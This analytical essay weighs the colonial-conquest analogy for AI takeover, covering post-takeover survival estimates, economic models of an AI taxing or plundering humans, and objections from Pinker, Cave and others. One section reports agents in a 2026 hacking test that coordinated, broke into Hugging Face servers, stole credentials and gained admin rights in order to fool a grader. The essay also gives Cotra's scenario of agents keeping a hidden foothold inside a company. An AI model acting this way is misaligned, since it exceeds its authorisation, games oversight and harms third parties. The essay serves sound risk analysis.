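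An AI's slight concern for people would also do little to protect those who got in its way while it was still fighting for control. Greenblatt estimates that there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and that such a motive would fail about a fifth of the time. After accounting for the fighting and the small chance that an AI would actively want people dead, he puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover at about 25 per cent and expects about half of all people to die. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort", and the figures are guesses.

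One reader put the probability that an AI would care about humans even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and gave an example of what such caring might amount to. Suppose an AI loses one unit of value for each person it kills, gains 1,000 from a star it uses itself and gains 10 from a star it gives to humans. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad for it as losing eight million stars, so it spares them. But it never gives them a star, because it gains more by using the star itself. Humanity gets what it needs to survive and no share of anything else.

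In another reply, John Clark Levin objects to the idea that industry would kill people as a side effect and they would not resist. He argues that humans would fight back, and he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. Colonial history partly supports him, since colonised peoples repeatedly fought for their land. But many of those wars ended between these extremes, with heavy losses and the survivors living under the victor's rule.

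### A small cost that an indifferent AI would not pay

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people are made of atoms the AI "can use for something else". A common objection is that the rest of the universe has far more resources. Soares replies that this would matter only if the AI had to choose between those resources and Earth's. If Earth's living things hold more energy than it takes to collect, an indifferent AI would collect it and then go on to the asteroids. It might also surround the sun with machines that capture all its light, which would freeze the Earth even if the AI never touched it.

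Pessimists sometimes make the same point with a billionaire. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the sun's light. The same share of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, which its owner could easily afford to send you but almost certainly will not. The example shows that people do not buy something just because they can afford it. Christiano's $100 example involves a similar sum but supports the opposite conclusion, that people will spend small sums on almost anything they care about a little. Rich people do give money to charity, but a particular stranger cannot count on getting any of it.

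Both sides, including Greenblatt, agree that an AI with full power and no reason to keep people alive would probably kill them. They disagree about whether an AI that had gone wrong badly enough to take over would still care a little about people, and what that care would look like.

Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in the right way, is almost as hard as making it share human values. An AI that did care about something like humans might replace them with an improved version. He compares this to preserving a wilderness but changing it to suit one's taste or to spare the animals suffering. The colonial counterpart is the schools to which the United States and Canada sent Indigenous children, where staff punished them for speaking their own languages. Many of the officials believed they were helping. Optimists answer that ordinary kindness includes asking people what they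 want and stopping if they object. The officials could have asked, so the disagreement is partly about how common such kindness is among people with power.

Soares also gives the AI a motive other than resources for getting rid of people. A humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching all of them. Carl Shulman answered in the same discussion that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and that running them would take few resources compared with feeding the people. If Shulman is right, the AI's own safety would not be a strong reason to kill people, but they would live under closer watch than any colonial government managed.

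### Taxing instead of plundering

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) accepts for the sake of argument the pessimists' assumption that an AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants to acquire resources. He asks when such an AI would still be better off leaving people something. In his example, the AI needs zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc.

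He begins with an AI that a government can still punish. Suppose stealing some zinc would gain the AI 100, buying it at the market price would gain it only 5, and being punished for stealing it would leave the AI 50 worse off than doing nothing. (These numbers are invented; Thompson's model uses symbols.) The AI will trade if it expects people to punish theft. They will punish it only if they would lose less by punishing than by accepting the theft. If they would lose 60 by accepting it and 30 by punishing, the AI trades. If they would lose 80 by punishing, they accept the theft, and the AI steals.

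Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals in neighbouring areas. People who lose all their zinc can move part of their production to a rival's territory. The AI can now either steal everything, which yields 100 this year and perhaps 10 in each later year, or take 40 every year and leave people enough that they stay.

The choice depends on how much the AI cares about the future. Economists express this as a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today. With a discount factor of 0.9, skimming is worth 40 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 400 in total, while stealing is worth 100 now plus 90 for all later years, or 190. The AI skims. With a factor of 0.5, skimming is worth only 80 and stealing 110, so the AI steals. Thompson's general condition for skimming is

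δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is the discount factor, S the gain from stealing everything, s what the AI gets in each later year, and T what it gets each year by skimming. With these numbers, the AI skims if δ is at least two thirds.

The rivals help only if people can leave and take their production with them, which is harder in work tied to a place, such as mining. Thompson's AIs compete for human workers, but AIs could also compete for other resources, which could make matters worse. Christiano thinks that if humanity dies out after a takeover, the most likely reason is a conflict among AIs, in which each takes resources from people in order not to lose.

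Thompson then supposes that the AI has no rivals, or that the rivals collude, as the powers at Berlin did. People can no longer flee, but taking everything from them still yields less over time, because they produce little if they expect to be robbed again. A ruler who expects to go on taking from a whole society has a stake in its prosperity, which the economist Mancur Olson called an "encompassing interest". Thompson concludes that a patient AI would tax people. It might even promise them a fixed rate or legal limits on what it could take, as some kings did, because people who feel secure produce more.

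Thompson thinks a superintelligence would be patient because, unlike a human ruler, it has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against proposals to build AIs that care only about the near future, which some researchers favour because such systems should be less inclined to seek power. In his model, a short-sighted AI takes everything at once. Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs would also gain less from taking over and be more willing to accept a deal with people. Both can be right, since short-sightedness may make a takeover less likely but its results worse if one happens.

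The last version is the hardest for people, because the AI gets only one chance to take from them and has no interest in what they produce later. Thompson adapts it from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule. The AI will steal any surplus, so people produce only what they need to live. It cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined, so to get more it has to pay first and wait for delivery.

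Whether it does so again depends on its patience. Suppose the AI values getting the zinc by trade at 30 and ignoring people to do something else at 20. It will pay in advance if the delay reduces the value of the zinc by no more than a third, and otherwise it will ignore people. This holds only if trade is worth more to the AI than ignoring people. In the taxation model, Thompson ranks trade as the AI's worst option, below even robbing people who have stopped producing much. If trade were worth only 5, as in the earlier example, the AI would ignore people however patient it was.

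Thompson does not apply his model to European colonisation, but he cites Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* (1994), an economic model of relations between Native Americans and white settlers, as one example of cooperation without a government to enforce it. The choice between raiding and trading depends heavily on the cost of fighting. If raiding a village for furs worth 100 would cost 80 in men, horses and powder, the settlers do better to buy the furs at any price below 80. If distant taxpayers pay for an army to do the fighting, a raid costs the settlers very little, and they have less reason to trade.

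Some writers on AI reason in the same way about systems that have not taken over. A very capable AI could earn a great deal lawfully, and it may prefer this to trying to seize power, which could fail and get it shut down. The argument is most convincing while people can still make an attack dangerous for the AI, and it weakens as the AI grows stronger and risks less by attacking.

### When people have nothing the AI wants

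The taxes Thompson describes depend on people producing something the AI would otherwise have to make itself. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. An AI might mine zinc far faster than people do, but mining would take time it could spend designing spacecraft. It could therefore gain more by leaving the mining to people and taking a share.

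The usual reply is that comparative advantage takes the workers' existence for granted. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but in most places their work no longer paid for their hay, and their numbers fell sharply. Europeans who reached the Americas could profit from peaceful trade with the people they met, and many did, but comparative advantage did not guarantee that trade would be more profitable than taking the land.

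Thompson's argument depends on the assumption that the AI always gets less after a theft than it would get from taxing. Suppose instead that after stealing everything, the AI sends its own machines into the mines and gets 50 a year rather than 10. Thompson's condition for taxing becomes 50δ ≥ 60, which no discount factor below 1 can satisfy. Even a very patient AI then takes the mines, because it gains more every year by running them itself. People could not prevent this by refusing to work, because the AI could still dig up the ore.

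Thompson also considers an AI that enslaves people. He argues that a patient owner would give them food, healthcare and education if this increased what they produced, so its self-interest would protect them from pointless cruelty. But on many Caribbean sugar plantations, owners worked enslaved people to death and bought others to replace them while the slave trade kept prices low. This served the owners' long-term interests, which lay in the plantation rather than in the lives of particular workers. An AI that could build robots would also be able to replace its human workers.

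Soares expects that an AI will eventually be able to turn the matter in people's bodies into better trading partners than people are. He writes that humans keep cows partly because they cannot yet turn them into anything more useful. Butterick's AI, like Butler's machines, might eventually stop needing people. Ants could do many useful jobs for humans, such as cleaning inside pipes, but nobody can explain the jobs to them or agree on a price with them. People can at least talk to an AI, so they would be more useful to it than ants are to people, but only as long as their work was worth more than their upkeep.

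If an AI wants nothing people own, Thompson's fallback is for people to bribe it. Such an AI would have no reason to steal but might do enormous damage by accident, for example through pollution, and people might pay it to stop. He reasons that the worse the damage, the more people would be willing to pay. But if the AI is self-sufficient and indifferent to everything people own, it is hard to see what they could pay it with. In that case, bargaining gives people no protection, and their main hope is the small motives that Greenblatt describes.

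People might try to secure a promise from the AI while it still needed them. The Spaniards made such promises to their allies in Mexico and broke them after the war. Some writers hope that concern for its reputation would make an AI keep its promises, since other powerful AIs might refuse to deal with one that had betrayed its makers. But European governments went on signing treaties with the United States even though it broke many of its treaties with Native American nations.

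## The objection that an AI is nothing like a colonial conqueror

The conquistadors wanted gold, land and rank, and the settlers in Australia wanted pasture. Many critics of the European-contact analogy object that an AI would want none of these things. On this view, people who expect it to behave like a conqueror are anthropomorphizing it, or attributing human motives or feelings to something that may not have them. If the critics are right, it hardly matters how few men Cortés had or how he won his allies, because an AI would have no reason to attempt a conquest.

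### Intelligence without ambition

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the colonial comparison in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), in a passage that Popular Science republished as *We're told to fear robots*. He says the comparison treats intelligence as a magic potion that creatures possess in different amounts. On this reasoning, humans have more of it than animals and have domesticated or exterminated them, and technologically advanced societies have enslaved or annihilated less advanced ones, so an AI with more of it than humans would do the same to humanity. Pinker thinks this makes about as much sense as worrying that jet planes, which fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize people's cattle.

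Pinker argues that the comparison rests on a confusion between intelligence and motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, but the goal has to come from somewhere else. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. Humans have both the ability to reason and urges to dominate rivals and amass resources because natural selection, a competitive process, produced them all. A designed mind need not have those urges. It could as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for human diners. Pinker concludes that no law of complex systems turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors".

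Pinker's later essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* repeats the sentence with "megalomaniacs" in place of "conquistadors". His argument applies equally to any story in which a clever machine wants to rule. He thinks such stories owe more to an old ranking of all creatures from low to high than to modern science. The philosopher Stephen Cave has connected the same habit of ranking by intelligence with the justification of empire.

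Pinker also doubts that an AI with a lust for power could do much to get it. He argues that knowledge of the world comes slowly, one subject at a time, by testing explanations against reality, and that a faster processor does not make events happen faster. Without human cooperation the AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat". He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that instantly designs a better chip for itself but then has to get it manufactured, which takes factories, enormous amounts of energy and materials from all over the world. In his later essay, Pinker adds that prophets of disaster underrate laws, norms and institutions. He points out that rich countries have long been able to put a government camera in every bar and bedroom but have not done so.

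Kokotajlo's three conquests concern what a small force can do once it tries, so he could be right even if machines have no will to power. His conclusion would then give no cause for alarm, though, and anyone who wants to draw a warning from the conquests needs a separate reason to think that an AI would try. The objection that an AI is like a brain in a vat, dependent on people to act for it, is weaker against Kokotajlo, because Cortés also depended on local cooperation and got it from allies who did not foresee the result.

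### Scarcity and territory

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has compared the contest between AI and humanity to a colonial war of guns against sticks. In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he uses the example of squirrels and humans, which he says he uses often. Squirrels know nothing of guns or traps, and he draws the same lesson from this as Yudkowsky and Soares draw from their Aztec general. Both of his comparisons describe a gap in ability, but neither gives the AI a motive.

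A critic who answered Yampolskiy in 2026 accepted that the colonial comparison captures the difference in power but argued that it puts the danger in the wrong place. Europeans conquered because resources were scarce and they were competing for territory. An AI has no hunger, needs no land and produces nothing until someone prompts it, so the only goals involved are human ones. Drive is not automatic even in humans, who can lose it through depression, and the critic sees no mechanism in present AI that could generate it. Even in the Americas, the worst harm came from disease, which neither side understood at the time.

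The critic prefers to compare AI with antibiotic-resistant bacteria. People bred these bacteria themselves, without any invasion, by using a powerful drug carelessly, and the critic expects harm from AI to build up in the same way. The comparison suits a danger that people create for themselves, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a thing without desires is no threat, since bacteria have no desires and still kill people. Resistant strains spread because antibiotics kill their competitors, and AI training also involves a kind of selection, since it strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward.

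The remark about prompts fits a chatbot that answers one question and stops. Companies now also run AI agents, which pursue a task through many steps, sometimes for days, and decide for themselves what to do next. A manager who tells an agent to cut the firm's delivery costs sets the goal, but the agent chooses the means, and the means were also what made the conquest of Mexico frightening.

### Why indifference would be enough

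People who worry about AI usually agree with Pinker that we shouldn't expect a machine to have human drives. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, responds to Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, who had cited an earlier version of Pinker's argument. Torres writes that the difference between an AI's mind and a human one is a main reason for concern, because it makes the AI hard to predict. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the think tank Sapience Project, finds that nearly all careful writers dismiss hostile machines as fantasy and think the risk comes from indifferent ones.

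The reasoning begins with Pinker's own premise that intelligence can serve any goal. An intelligent system's goal might be to cure diseases, win at chess or make paperclips. Whatever the goal, the system will usually achieve more of it with more money, computing power, energy and information, and none of it if somebody switches the system off. This is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all find resources, survival and freedom from interference useful. Eden traces one form of the claim to Omohundro (2008), who argued that self-preservation may be a basic drive, and another to Bostrom (2014), who argued that it may emerge in a superintelligence without anyone programming it.

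If the AI is also indifferent to people, as in the case Soares considers, it has a reason to take what they use and to stop them from switching it off. Suppose a water company tells a very capable AI to forecast floods as accurately as possible. The AI would do better with more sensors, computers and electricity. If its goal gives no weight to the hospital on the same power line, it has no reason to leave the hospital any electricity.

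Torres illustrates this with builders who destroy ant colonies to put up a suburb. They do so without hating ants, because they want houses and are powerful enough that the ants' wishes make no difference. Shermer had quoted the science writer Michael Chorost, who argued that an AI without feelings could not want anything. Torres answers that a bulldozer with its throttle wedged open can wreck a city without feelings, and borrows the scholar Olle Häggström's example of a heat-seeking missile, which can find its target without them. Pinker would probably have to agree, because his later essay explains purpose as control guided by the difference between how things are and a goal state, and counts it among the things that machines can have.

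He argues that stories in which an AI floods a town to keep a reservoir at the right level are self-refuting, because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but cannot understand a simple request. He says that interpreting what people mean and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence.

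This reply is hard to reconcile with Pinker's distinction between thinking and wanting. If being smart is not the same as wanting something, then understanding an instruction is not the same as wanting to carry it out as intended. A swindler who understands exactly what his victims want is better at swindling them. Pinker's point about testing is stronger, because it depends only on people taking reasonable care.

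The instrumental convergence argument applies best to goals that an AI can always serve a little better. An AI that only has to book a train ticket gains nothing from a second data centre once it has booked the ticket. The argument also describes what would be useful to an AI, not what a particular AI will do. A system might never plan far enough ahead to see a use for more resources, or its goals might include leaving other people's property alone.

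Much therefore depends on how exact an AI's concern for people must be for them to survive. Torres holds that a superintelligence with even slightly misaligned goals could cause human extinction, and compares getting values nearly right to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number. Greenblatt and Christiano base their estimates of survival after a takeover on an AI caring very slightly about people. They treat values more like a recipe, in which a pinch of an ingredient still flavours the dish. Neither comparison is evidence about how an AI's values go wrong.

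### Ants in place of Aztecs

Torres answers the charge of anthropomorphism with an example about builders instead of colonisers. This defends the conclusion that a capable AI could be dangerous, but with a different argument that does not depend on the history of European contact.

History can still illustrate the reply. Gold is useful for almost any purpose, and men who wanted estates, titles, churches or a comfortable old age all went to Mexico and Peru to get it. A settler in Australia could fence off a waterhole without hating the people who drank there. In these cases, people with different aims sought the same resources and did terrible harm to those who already held them. But the conquerors and settlers were all human, with the drives that Pinker lists, so the cases can't show whether people without ambition would have done the same. The conquests therefore only illustrate the claim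 that an AI would have a motive, though they remain an existence proof that a small force can win.

The change of motive weakens the custody use more, because much of what we know about life under colonial governments follows from what those governments wanted from people. An AI that had no use for people would not send them to mission schools or make them pay a hut tax. Someone who answers Pinker by saying that the AI will be indifferent cannot then use Mexico or the Congo to predict what its rule would be like.

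### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

A wider objection applies to nearly every analogy in the debate about AI, including those with aliens, octopuses, engineered viruses and sorcerers' apprentices. Some critics complain that writers choose these comparisons for the feeling they produce and then treat them as evidence. A typical example compares training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which is charming when small but can maul people as an adult. The writer could have chosen a golden retriever instead. People have raised both animals, and the comparison gives no reason to expect an AI to turn out like the chimpanzee.

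The critics accept that the chimpanzee example shows that a creature might behave well for years and then stop. To show that this is likely, they argue, a writer would also have to count the animals that keep behaving well, such as retrievers. Otherwise, people may mistake a vivid comparison for a model of how AIs work. The conquistador comparison is open to the same objection. Traders, missionaries and shipwrecked sailors also arrived among strangers with unfamiliar tools, but writers who want to alarm their readers seldom compare AIs to them.

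Defenders reply that nobody can examine a superintelligence yet, so every forecast is a guess based on something else. A critic who rejects analogies and calls his own forecast a straightforward extrapolation of current trends is also choosing which past changes the future will resemble, though the choice is harder to see. Defenders also suggest comparing the first analogy with a second, less alarming one and explaining which fits better and why. This seems right to me for the colonial case too, but the explanation has to come from facts about AI, which is what the critics wanted.

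### Made by the people it would conquer

The most important of those facts is that people make AIs, a point Carlsmith weighed against the comparison with chimpanzees. Some critics of analogies use it to argue that AIs would develop within human society, rather than arriving from outside as colonial conquerors did. In their account, companies design AIs for jobs that people do now and train them on human writing, so the AIs share many human concepts. Customers want systems they can trust, companies test their systems and drop the ones that behave badly, and governments tighten the rules as the stakes rise.

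In 2018, Pinker described AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop in small steps and test before use. But engineers do not write a modern AI's goals the way they write a mapping program's code. They set tasks, reward results that look right, and let training adjust the system. Pinker contrasts evolved minds with designed ones, but a trained system has features of both. If cheating on a test earns the reward, training strengthens cheating, even if the engineers did not intend it.

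Because people build AI, the roles in the analogy also change. An AI's developers are less like Moctezuma than like the governor who could give Cortés orders but failed to stop him when he defied them.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skill of tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent was supposed to work alone and break into a particular program through one specified weakness. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

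Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened for METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do. The agents had worked out the correct answers within hours, but they believed that an automated grader would also check how each agent had found its answer. They broke into Hugging Face's servers mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI was running no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they had.

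The investigators had an AI sort the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour by motive, allowing several motives per agent. It labelled 97 agents as interested in the grader, 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. The agents also took over someone else's rented cloud machine, which gave them better internet access. By 13 July they held administrator rights over an internal OpenAI software system, and the investigators are not sure what use, if any, the agents made of them.

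This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Nobody told the agents to collect credentials, and they needed neither food nor land, but they sought access because it was useful for passing a test. The investigators describe no sign of hatred or a wish to rule. Pinker's remark that no program had made a move towards taking over the lab was fair in 2018 but is harder to defend now, although these agents were trying to pass a test, not take over OpenAI.

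The incident also bears on his claim that an intelligent machine would understand what people meant, since these agents did understand. In their recorded reasoning, they often acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside the task, and one wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Wijk and colleagues report that such scruples very rarely changed what the agents did.

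The agents did not treat one another as the conquistadors did, or as builders treat ants. Cortés and Pizarro fought other Spaniards, whereas these agents shared discoveries freely and did not try to live off others' work. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, and one reasoned, "We should obey collective." Andrew Hall, who studies the political economy of superintelligence at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called this focus on collective effort one of the report's most striking findings, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

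An agent indifferent to everything but its own score would not obviously volunteer for such a sacrifice. Many of the volunteers, however, believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that agents had learned in training to cooperate with other agents in some settings. The language of sacrifice may come from the human writing on which such models are trained, in which case it should not be read as a soldier's loyalty. But a system without evolved instincts could still have something like a human motive, since training on what people write and reward might produce one.

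Cotra (2026), who helped to investigate the incident, discusses it in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Six months earlier, the publicly known cheating consisted of single agents editing tests or looking up answers. She thinks the incident was more than half of the way from there to a full AI takeover. She fears that a later group of agents could keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company, recruit newer models and gradually gain control of the company's work. People would keep supplying the computers throughout, which is one answer to Pinker's brain-in-a-vat argument. A reader of her essay suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and found communication and concealment useful. That explanation involves no rebellion, but the danger remains because it describes instrumental convergence.

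The evidence has serious gaps. The agents were taking a hacking test with some safeguards deliberately switched off, and about 95 per cent of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. It is unknown how often agents doing ordinary office tasks would behave this way, although agents at other companies have also set up unauthorised message boards. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. This is also evidence against the idea that an AI is transparent to other AIs, or to anyone who can open its files.

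The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine both questions after such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Testing the same model in other situations would be the easiest way to find out whether the agents would have done something worse. The investigators had no access to the model, and OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted it and closed it to its own researchers.

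## The objection that the story is told from the colonisers' side

Pinker doubts that an AI would behave like a conqueror, but other critics are more troubled by how the analogy treats the conquered. First, they say, it turns colonised peoples into passive victims of a conquest that was soon over. Second, the fear of a superior intelligence is a colonisers' fear, common among people who justified their rule by their intelligence. Third, the analogy assigns the roles wrongly, since companies may be a better match for an empire, and AIs may be closer to its subjects than to its soldiers.

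### What the conquistadors told the king

Conquistadors needed royal approval, so they had a reason to tell the king that the work was nearly done. When Francisco de Montejo asked to invade Yucatán, he followed a formula, assuring the king that the land was rich and exaggerating how much of it the Spaniards already held. Cortés had made similar claims about the Mexican coast a decade earlier. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall blames such letters for the "myth of completion", the belief that the Spaniards quickly finished their conquests and that Native people willingly submitted. Claiming that a people had already submitted also let the Spaniards treat those who fought on as traitors and put them to death. Historians still write of a "Great Maya Revolt" in Yucatán, although "revolt" hardly fits people the Spaniards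 did not yet govern. The last independent Maya kingdom, in what is now Guatemala, held out until 1697.

Restall also attacks the myth of native desolation, the idea that the conquest destroyed Indigenous cultures altogether. SuperSummary's *Chapter 6 Summary & Analysis* reports his argument that neither the Mexica (the people of Tenochtitlan) nor the Incas took the Spaniards for gods. He traces that story to Columbus, whose letters use the Spanish word *cielo*, which can mean "sky" or "heaven". In Restall's account, Indigenous people fought on both sides for their own political aims. Publishers Weekly's review of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes the conflict as "in many respects a civil war between natives".

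*Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, complained that Restall sometimes attacks straw men and that earlier historians had already debunked much of the familiar story, especially around 1992, the 500th anniversary of Columbus's voyage. This criticises the book's novelty, not its history. Popular versions have lagged behind the specialists. A writer for ICT, an Indigenous news outlet, complained that the familiar story still "makes Native people seem invisible or powerless".

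Kokotajlo's essay avoids much of this objection. He rejects the legend that the Aztecs and Incas thought the Spaniards were gods, and calls the conquistadors' enemies "pretty smart". He notes that when Cortés launched his uprising from Tlaxcala, many city-states stayed loyal to Tenochtitlan, some tried to remain neutral, and some joined him and later left.

His summary of the results is more open to this objection. He writes that Cortés ruled Mexico two years after invading it, which is roughly what Cortés wanted the king to believe. In August 1521 Cortés held a ruined city and depended on allies whose armies were far larger than his. He also asks why no local ruler got the better of the newcomers, but he overlooks the Tlaxcalans, who for a while used the Spaniards for their own ends. Tenochtitlan had fought them for generations without conquering them, and a few hundred well-armed Spaniards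 helped them destroy it. If the alliance was a mistake, it became one only as more Spaniards kept arriving.

The complaint applies more to Miller. In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, he writes that in history the stronger party often dictates the future while "the weaker party effectively loses all agency", which is close to the view Restall criticises.

At least one writer on AI has looked at the war from the other side. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, a note on the forum LessWrong, considers what the Mexica could have done better. Cortés came without the king's approval, so if they had driven him off, the next expedition might have been quite different. The writer could not tell whether this would have helped, and was struck by how little hindsight helps a layperson. Anyone who wants to draw advice for humanity from the Mexica's mistakes has the same difficulty,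 because it is not clear which of their decisions were mistakes.

### Tlaxcala under the Spanish Crown

Central Mexico had many smaller Indigenous states, most of which outlived the Aztec empire. Some had been subject to the Aztecs, while others, such as Tlaxcala, had been independent. Lockhart's *Complex Municipalities*, a study of two of these states, describes such states as lasting in recognisable form through the sixteenth century, and often to the end of the colonial period or beyond. They gave rural institutions their shape and organisational core.

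Tlaxcala was one of Lockhart's two examples, and its council used the alliance with Cortés to make a claim on the Crown. Around 1552, according to *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule*, the council decided to commission the Lienzo de Tlaxcala, an epic painting in the Native pictographic style, to impress the history of the alliance on King Charles V. Ten years later, the council's minutes recorded that Tlaxcala's rulers had met Cortés in friendship and given the Spaniards everything they needed. The minutes left out that the Tlaxcalans had fought him hard before allying with him. This omission strengthened their case that Cortés had promised to free them from tribute and give them several towns, and that the Crown should honour his word.

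The Tlaxcalans got part of what they wanted. According to Wikipedia, their privileges included the right to carry guns, ride horses and hold noble titles. Other Indigenous peoples had fewer such rights, and the privileges later caused a good deal of resentment. Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* describes a manuscript of royal concessions to the Tlaxcalans, dated 1732 to 1808. By then they had been reminding the Crown of their services for two centuries, because the Spaniards often failed to keep their promises. Mexico News Daily's *Tlaxcala's role in the Conquest led to ongoing cultural repercussions* describes several occasions when the Tlaxcalans had to fight to make colonial officials recognise their rights, sometimes by appealing directly to the Crown.

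After the war, Spain broke its treaties with its allies, but it only partly betrayed Tlaxcala, whose leaders could contest their treatment before a king who had some reason to listen. This does little to weaken the analogy as an argument about AI takeover, because by 1552 Spain held the power and the Tlaxcalans had to petition its king.

The objection matters more for the custody use, which looks to colonial Mexico for a picture of life under a stronger power. That picture has to include councils, petitions and lobbying. Defenders of a darker picture can point to forced labour in the silver mines of Potosí, the destruction of temples, the suppression of Indigenous religions, and the fall of central Mexico's Indigenous population by well over half in the century after Cortés landed. Tlaxcala's council worked under these terrible conditions, so its success is evidence of its skill rather than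 of mild rule.

The council also succeeded partly because the Crown was an ocean away from its colonists, did not fully trust them, and wanted Tlaxcalan help to expand New Spain to the north and south. People living under an AI would have similar leverage only if some other authority could overrule the AI and wanted something from them. If an AI rewarded the human faction that helped it win, that faction might live better than everyone else but still have to keep reminding the AI of its help to hold on to its privileges.

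### A fear that those who ruled might have

Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, argues that Western fears of superintelligence come partly from a long history of using intelligence to justify rule. He begins with Plato's then-radical proposal that philosophers should govern. A generation later, Aristotle appealed to degrees of reason to defend the existing order, claiming that some people are masters by nature and others slaves, and that men have more reason than women.

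For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans more often justified power by birth or the will of God, and valued piety above cleverness. Cave thinks this began to change in the seventeenth century, partly because colonial expansion needed a moral defence. Europeans could claim that colonised peoples were less intelligent and so unfit to rule themselves or their lands, and could present taking over as a duty. The Victorian cleric Frederic Farrar excused the destruction of "primitive peoples", including the Tasmanians, by saying that they had added nothing to the world's knowledge or arts. Cave also explains in The Good Robot's *The Mythology of AI with Stephen Cave* that superior technology was the means of conquest, and that Europeans took it as proof of their right to conquer.

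Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", tried to measure mental ability. American psychologists sympathetic to eugenics later turned intelligence into a single number and used it to rank races and classes. Cave takes no position on whether general intelligence is a sound scientific concept. He argues that people who grew up with this ranking will expect a more intelligent machine to do to them what their ancestors did to others. In *Intelligence*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, he writes that if the top places in society belong to the brainiest, people should expect bigger-brained robots to send them to the bottom. He credits Wells with making the same connection through the Martians. The historian Rees adds that humans always score higher when they measure animals against themselves, but can't be sure of this with AI.

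If Cave is right, the people who gained most from ranking humans by intelligence should worry most. He cites the researcher Kate Crawford's remark that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence were affluent white men. He suggests that such men must either give way to cleverer machines or give up the belief that justified their own position. People outside that elite might worry less, since others who claim to be superior already oppress them.

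The evidence for this is thin. Crawford was describing a public debate in 2016, not reporting a survey, and affluent white men were also prominent in the computer industry and the press, so they would probably have been the loudest voices on any question about AI. Even good evidence would show only where the fear comes from. A retired burglar may fit heavy locks because he remembers how easily he got into other people's houses. His past explains the locks, but whether he needs them depends on the risk of burglary in his street. His past may even make him a better judge of locks than his neighbours. Cave writes only that the fear becomes "easier to understand", not that it is mistaken.

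Aristotle's argument was also about who should rule, whereas using the contact analogy to warn of an AI takeover requires only a claim about who could. Someone who thinks intelligence gives nobody a right to rule can still fear an AI that could take over.

Cave's history is a stronger objection to some of the premises behind the fear. In their 2014 article, Hawking and his co-authors wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Cave replies that people in the eighteenth century would have put industriousness and frugality first, and that even Galton thought great achievement also took zeal and hard work. If a society's power has many sources, an AI far more intelligent than people may still lack some of what it would need to overpower them.

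Explanations of the conquests can also adopt the colonisers' view. Miller introduces his cases by describing what happens when "a significantly smarter and better organized agent" arrives somewhere. Applied to Cortés, "smarter" repeats the conquerors' own account of why they won. Kokotajlo attributes the Spaniards' cunning to practice. He rejects inborn talent as the explanation because too many gifted men would have had to come from one small region at one time.

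### Companies as the empire

Other critics accept the colonial comparison but see the companies that build AI as the empire. *Empire of AI* (2026), a blog post about the journalist Karen Hao's book of that name, summarises her argument that AI companies train their systems on the unpaid work, language and culture of people everywhere. In her account, communities in poorer countries supply data, minerals and cheap labour, and elites in rich countries collect the rewards. Lobo's *The Silicon Conquistadors*, a book chapter on digital colonialism, starts from a similar inequality between those who hold a great deal of data and those who hold very little.

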